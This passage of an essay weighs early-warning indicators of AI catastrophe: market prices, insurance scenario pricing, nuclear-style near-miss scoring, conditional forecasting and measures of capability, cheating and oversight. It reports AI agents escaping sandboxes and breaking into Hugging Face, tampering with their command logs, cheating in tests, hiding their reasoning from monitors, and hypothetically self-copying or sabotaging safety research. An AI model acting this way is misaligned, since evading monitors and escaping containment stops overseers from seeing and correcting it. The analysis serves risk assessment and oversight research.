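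Before the Challenger disaster, shuttles had come home safely despite problems with the same seals, especially after cold launches. No safeguard had been shown to work in colder weather, so those flights were mainly a sign that the fault was real, though someone could have taken them as proof that the shuttle could tolerate it.

The July break-in gave mixed evidence about risk. Hugging Face's defences eventually stopped the agents, which is mildly reassuring about ordinary hackers too. But OpenAI's sandboxes had already failed, and the agents showed no sign of trying to hurt anyone. The lack of injuries is therefore weak evidence of what agents with other goals would have done. On balance, people who had not expected such an escape should be more worried.

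The incident also counts against the idea that a dangerous AI would give no sign at all, because the agents left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. This supports Cowen, but the warning, the clearest of the year, appeared in server logs. Share prices rose that summer, so an analyst who waited for them to fall would have missed it.

### What happens when people act on an indicator

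People respond to warnings, and their response can keep losses small, as the Y2K repairs may have done. Suppose that extra security spending after a frightening incident lowers the chance of serious trouble within five years from 80% to 40% if AI is dangerous, and leaves it at 20% if AI is safe. Five calm years would then multiply the odds that AI is dangerous by 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. Without the extra spending, the multiplier would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Someone who started with a 10% probability that AI is dangerous should therefore lower it only to 7.7%, not to 2.7%.

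A response to a warning sign may remove the danger or only the sign. Better sandboxes could reduce both to some extent. Faster repairs to customers' software would reduce losses from theft, but they would not make an AI company's own agents more trustworthy. If cyber costs fell as a result, people might worry less about untrustworthy agents even though nobody had worked on that problem.

Governments can also control a price directly. According to Ferguson, controls on the capital market explain why British long-term interest rates rose only modestly during the First World War and fell during the Second. One of Britain's main financial indicators therefore improved while London was being heavily bombed. A government that feared a panic over AI might likewise support bond prices or close exchanges.

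Even without such controls, a price becomes less useful as a warning if officials promise to act on it. Suppose an AI company's shares are worth $100 if its product is safe, but there is a 20% chance of an accident that would halve their value. The shares should then trade at $90. Now suppose officials announce that if the price falls below $95, they will inspect the company and remove the danger at no cost to it. Investors who expect an inspection will pay $100. But at that price officials will not inspect, so the shares are worth only $90. No price is consistent with what officials will do at that price, so traders cannot settle on one that officials could use to decide whether to act.

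A related problem is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. When people use a measure as a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. Subprime lending is a partial example. Lenders used credit scores to decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate, and analysts were reassured because the average borrower's score rose between 2000 and 2005. But Gerardi and colleagues show that over the same period another part of the risk grew, because borrowers were taking out larger loans relative to the value of their homes, and that investors could not easily see the full increase in borrowing.

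AI companies would face similar temptations if governments or investors judged them by a few short-run indicators. Without lying, a company could record security work as ordinary engineering, define an "incident" so narrowly that few events counted, or settle claims privately before they affected its insurance premiums. A regulator could reduce the problem by using several indicators and checking the records behind them.

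AI systems may themselves influence the indicator, a difficulty that lenders and banks did not have. If a company counts incidents by searching the records of its agents' commands, agents that tamper with those records, as some did in July, will lower the count.

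## Methods that turn extreme scenarios into checkable quantities

Prices can stay stable until very late, so some researchers instead start by describing a disaster in detail. They then look for something in the description that people can estimate, count or check soon.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

An insurer usually starts from past claims, but for a disaster without any, it can invent one and work out what it would owe. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing this routinely for AI. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those known to God alone. They want to move as many as possible from the last group to the second, because nobody can put a probability on an event that nobody has thought of. Each round has four steps:

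1. A team at a government agency, an insurer or a non-profit writes a detailed story. In one example, a terrorist makes a nerve agent with an AI model's help and spreads it on New York subway trains, exposing 5,000 passengers.
2. Underwriters, who judge and price risks for insurers, estimate how likely the event is in a given period and how much it would cost.
3. The team combines these figures with those for earlier scenarios and real events, and publishes the result for decision-makers.
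4. The team writes a new story, and the process starts again.

In the loss model, each kind of catastrophe strikes at random with a steady average frequency, λ, and causes an average loss, ξ. The expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long failure of a large cloud provider | 1 in 20 | $30 billion | $1.5 billion |
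| Attack on the power grid | 1 in 200 | $200 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Nerve agent on trains | 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $0.1 billion |

The total is $2.6 billion a year. The model also shows how far a single year could stray from that average. If each loss is exactly the size in the table, the standard deviation is:

√(0.05 × 30² + 0.005 × 200² + 0.001 × 100²) ≈ $16 billion

The grid attack makes up 38% of the expected loss but 78% of the variance (the sum under the square root), so someone preparing for a very bad year should worry about it most.

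The same figures can help set a safety budget. If AI companies could halve the chance of the subway attack by reporting suspicious requests to the police, that would save an expected $50 million a year, the most the reporting system would be worth for this purpose alone.

People who look only at past losses would miss most of the $2.6 billion. If they included 30% of it, their estimate would be too low by 0.7 × $2.6 billion, or about $1.8 billion. Carpenter and colleagues count this difference as a benefit of their method, but the method's estimate is better only if the underwriters are roughly right. The model assumes that their errors average to zero. If all of them are too optimistic, as several banks were about house prices before 2008, more rounds will repeat the mistake.

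The sum can also count some losses twice, since an attack on the grid might cause the cloud provider's outage. The researchers acknowledge that one real catastrophe can trigger another, which their basic model leaves out.

The method separates the scenario writers from the underwriters because a writer who has spent weeks imagining a catastrophe may start to find it likely. An underwriter who did not write the story can more easily call it far-fetched. This works only if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. If the stories frighten the underwriters too, one inflated estimate could push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay AI. The danger is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance a bad one.

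A detailed scenario is easier to cost, but events will almost certainly not follow it exactly. Underwriters therefore have to estimate how often similar events will happen, and they may disagree about what counts as similar. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much detail is enough. They also suggest keeping some scenarios secret, because an AI system trying to avoid detection could read the published ones and do something else.

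### The terrorism insurance model

The American government already runs part of this process for terrorism. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose that it do the same for AI. The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $60 billion in today's money, according to the Washington Examiner's *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program*. Congress responded with a law that requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the government to paying most of the losses above a threshold.

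Since 2016 the Treasury has also collected figures from insurers in a yearly "data call", which since at least 2020 has included a new imaginary attack each year. In the 2026 scenario, hijackers crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury gives the exact location and building types. Insurers estimate the damage, lost business and injury claims, and how much they and the government would each pay. More than 700 companies may have taken part in 2017, compared with 57 in a similar exercise at Lloyd's of London in 2023. The whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

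At that price an AI version seems worth trying, but the existing programme is weaker evidence for it than Carpenter and colleagues suggest. They argue that underwriters' discipline would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters. But according to the 2025 paper, the scenario part of the data call mainly collects estimates of how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. It therefore shows that insurers can estimate the cost of an attack, which is easier than estimating its likelihood.

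The data call also measures what insurers would owe, which can be far less than the damage. An insurer that had excluded AI from all its policies could truthfully report that it would owe nothing after an AI disaster. In an AI version, insurers would have to report losses before applying exclusions, and someone else would have to estimate the losses of people without insurance.

The results also can't be compared from year to year, because the scenario changes each time. If the Treasury asked about the same AI scenario every year, a rise in the result from $50 billion to $90 billion would show that the economy had become more exposed to that kind of failure. The result would then be a short-run indicator, although it would still not measure the chance of the failure.

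Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and could set off further catastrophes, which would strain a method built for a single attack. They reply that many people thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001, and that a thriving market now exists. But the government pays for most of the damage from the worst attacks, so the market's growth does not show that insurers can price those attacks. AI also changes faster than terrorism does. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which is more hopeful than most about insuring AI, expects traditional actuarial models to struggle to keep up.

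### Scoring near misses

Near-miss analysis assesses how close a real event came to being much worse. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this for decades. A review committee recommended it in 1978, and the NRC set up a permanent programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Nuclear power plants must report certain faults by law. Each year, reviewers examine 100 to 200 of these reports in full and set aside about 85%. For the serious cases that are left, analysts enter what broke into a computer model of the plant and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the reactor core been damaged.

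Here is a small example with invented numbers. A plant loses its outside electricity supply. It has two emergency generators, each with a 5% chance of failing, and if both fail there is a 10% chance that the staff cannot restore power in time. The probability of core damage is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00025

If one generator was already out for repair, the probability is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which is 20 times higher. In both cases the lights come back on and nobody is hurt, but the second is much closer to a disaster.

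Analysts can also score a fault that had no effect at the time. Suppose the generator was broken for 30 days during which the outside supply never failed. If the supply has a 3% chance of failing each year, the chance of a failure in those 30 days was about 0.25%. The broken generator therefore added about 0.0025 × (0.005 − 0.00025), or roughly 1 in 85,000, to the probability of core damage.

According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, such a fault counts as a "precursor" if it added at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant precursor" at 1 in 1,000. The highest score in the NRC's list is 0.4, for a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks. Adding up the scores of all significant precursors in a period gives the number of core-damage accidents one would expect from such events:

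| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | More than 30 | About 1 |
| 1980s | 12 | 0.044 |
| 1990s | 3 | 0.011 |
| 2000 to mid-2024 | 1 | 0.006 |

The list leaves out Three Mile Island because the core there was actually damaged. One accident in the 1970s fits an expected number of about one, though a single case is a weak test. The later rows are more useful because they show that precursor scores can change while the accident count stays at zero. American power reactors had no core-damage accidents in any of those periods, but the scores fell by more than four-fifths, though some of the fall could come from better models rather than safer plants.

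A precursor score does not predict which near miss will recur as an accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and NRC analysts later scored the event at only 0.001. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse event, a valve of the same type stuck open at Three Mile Island and helped cause the meltdown.

### What an AI version would need

LawAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks last summer. To score these failures, analysts would first have to agree on an AI equivalent of core damage. One candidate is an AI system running on computers for a week without anyone responsible knowing.

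Suppose an agent has already escaped its test environment. Someone might estimate a 5% chance that it tries to copy itself to other computers, a 40% chance that the owners of those computers fail to notice, and a 30% chance that the developer also fails to notice. Multiplying these gives 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.006, which happens to equal the NRC's score for the worst American near miss since 2000, a badly corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

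The two numbers would not be equally reliable, because engineers regularly test pumps and generators and know how often they fail, while nobody has a comparable record of how often escaped agents try to copy themselves. If the 5% could reasonably be anything from 0.1% to 50%, the result ranges from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 17. The investigation of the July break-in did not cover this question, so it did not narrow the range.

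The safeguards may also fail together. If a company uses one model to do the work and a copy of it to check the work, both may miss the same problem, and multiplying their separate failure rates will greatly underestimate the chance that both fail. The NRC also has to account for shared causes of failure, but an AI model, unlike a generator, might try to get around the people inspecting it.

An AI programme would also need compulsory reporting, because under a voluntary system the most careful companies could look the most dangerous simply by reporting more incidents. Its analysts should have no stake in the result. The NRC keeps its precursor work independent of the staff who license plants, and gives plant owners 30 days to comment on an analysis before it becomes final. Even rough scores could show whether this year's incidents had passed more safeguards than last year's, provided analysts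 applied the same assumptions to every escape.

### Finding questions that would change people's minds

Conditional forecasting links a distant event to one that people can check soon. A forecaster estimates the chance of the near event, and then the chance of the catastrophe both if the near event happens and if it does not. The three answers have to fit together:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event)

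For example, someone might estimate a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of a breakthrough in AI safety. If the breakthrough would lower the risk to 6.2%, its absence must raise the risk to about 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. This person has said in advance how much either result should change their estimate. Mowshowitz complained that Cowen had never done this.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 worried about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff of the study's funder and by people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared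 with 31 for the typical worried participant.

A group of sceptics and a group worried about AI forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

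The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. The table gives median answers to five of the questions. The two risk columns show the estimated chance of existential catastrophe if the event happens and if it does not.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (worried) | Chance (sceptics) | Risk (worried) | Risk (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% or 23% | 1% or 0.1% |
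| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% or 32% | 0.1% or 0.1% |
| Superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% or 17% | 1% or 0.02% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% or 25% | 0.1% or 0.1% |
| A question about cyberattacks | 20% | 10% | 21% or 21% | 0.12% or 0.10% |

The finding in the first row was among the best at narrowing the gap. Learning whether it was true would be expected to reduce the disagreement between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. If true, it would raise the typical sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but only to 1%, and the sceptics thought the finding very unlikely. The July agents met only part of its description.

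Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how several surprises together would affect people. If ten questions each removed 5% of the remaining gap without overlapping, the gap would shrink by about 40%. Real questions would overlap, so the gap would probably shrink by less.

The last two rows matter most for Cowen's argument. Faster economic growth would not have changed the typical member's view in either group, and the question about cyberattacks hardly changed anyone's. The participants spent only about ten minutes on each question, and 22 people is a small sample. But they disagreed strongly and were looking for evidence that could settle the matter, and they did not find it in the kind of quantity Cowen asks for.

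Each group's most informative question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. Giving weight to this could be sensible, because a trusted colleague would presumably have a reason for changing their mind. But it is a poor indicator for outsiders, since it relies on someone else's judgment.

The two groups disagreed partly about timing. The worried group gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and very low human well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Evidence about the speed of AI progress might therefore be more useful than any single question in the table.

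Later work gives that idea some support. People will know by about 2030 whether the slow or the rapid world in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey was closer to the truth. An expert who accepted the median estimates of catastrophe in each world and thought the two worlds equally likely would start at 3% and move to 1% or 5% by then. But those estimates come from experts as a group and do not show that sceptics would move as far. The institute also plans to use the 2030 questions from the 2022 tournament to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term dangers.

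### Putting dates in a scenario: *AI 2027*

A scenario is easier to check if it gives a date for each step. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, follows the fictional company OpenBrain almost month by month. OpenBrain's AI agents take over more and more of its research until they are far more capable than people. The story then splits into one ending where the race continues and AI kills everyone, and another where the company slows down and people stay in control.

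Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The scenario's most important prediction for 2026 is how much AI speeds up AI research. AI assistance makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster early in the year and about twice as fast by the end. In November 2026 METR, which had seen internal data from Anthropic, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI. The comparison is inexact because the scenario's figure is for algorithms and METR's is for finished models, but the prediction looks very good.

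The scenario was less accurate about computing power. In it, OpenBrain trains its leading public model of late 2025 with 10²⁷ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier. Progress at Anthropic, at least, took much less computation than the scenario assumed. Another prediction, that share prices would rise by 30% during 2026, can't be checked until the year ends in a few weeks.

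This record supports the scenario's claims about the speed of AI progress but gives almost no evidence about which ending is more likely, because the two endings share every event until late 2027. A reader who in 2025 gave extinction a 10% chance if events followed the scenario up to that point should still give it 10% after every 2026 prediction comes true.

The dangerous part of a scenario can be tested only if the scenario makes dated predictions that differ between its good and bad endings. For instance, its authors could predict how often, by June 2027, agents in a standard test would secretly weaken safety research if the world were heading for the bad ending, and how often if it were heading for the good one. Sceptics could then give their own figures for the same test.

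### Ability, cheating and oversight

Capability tests measure in a laboratory what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer or working for a day without help. They often give the earliest warning, because a model can become able to do harm long before it does any. They also give many false alarms, because the skills they test for also make a model useful.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows why these tests matter. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

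This kind of reassurance lasts only while models' abilities are limited. If limited ability is the main thing keeping the risk low, the risk will rise with capability unless safeguards improve too. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed suggests there is less time to improve them than there seemed to be a year ago. Costs would not reflect the added risk until something went wrong.

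Tests can measure how often AI agents break rules when they have the chance. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 25 test scenarios, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Even the lower rate would mean 8,000 cases in a million similar tasks. Most such cheating is minor, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test, so the rate alone is hard to interpret. A rise from one model to the next on new scenarios would be more informative, especially if the cheating also became more serious.

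The third measure is how well people can see what an AI system is doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a monitor something to check. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this check is becoming less reliable. The newest models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

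Weaker monitoring can make the other indicators look better. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 forbidden actions. A monitor that catches 99% of them reports 990 and misses 10. If newer agents make the same number of attempts but the monitor now catches only 90%, it reports 900 and misses 100. The incident count falls by 9%, while undetected attempts rise tenfold. Anyone who publishes an incident count should also publish what share of deliberately planted violations the monitor caught.

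All three measures could worsen well before costs rise. Capability would probably rise first, because the other two become dangerous mostly in systems that can already do harm. A loss of oversight could also come early, and it deserves more attention than it gets because actions that nobody notices don't appear in recorded costs. Near-miss scores would come later, since they require a real incident, though not a harmful one. Insurers' estimates for a fixed scenario would rise early only if businesses came to depend more on the system that fails in it.
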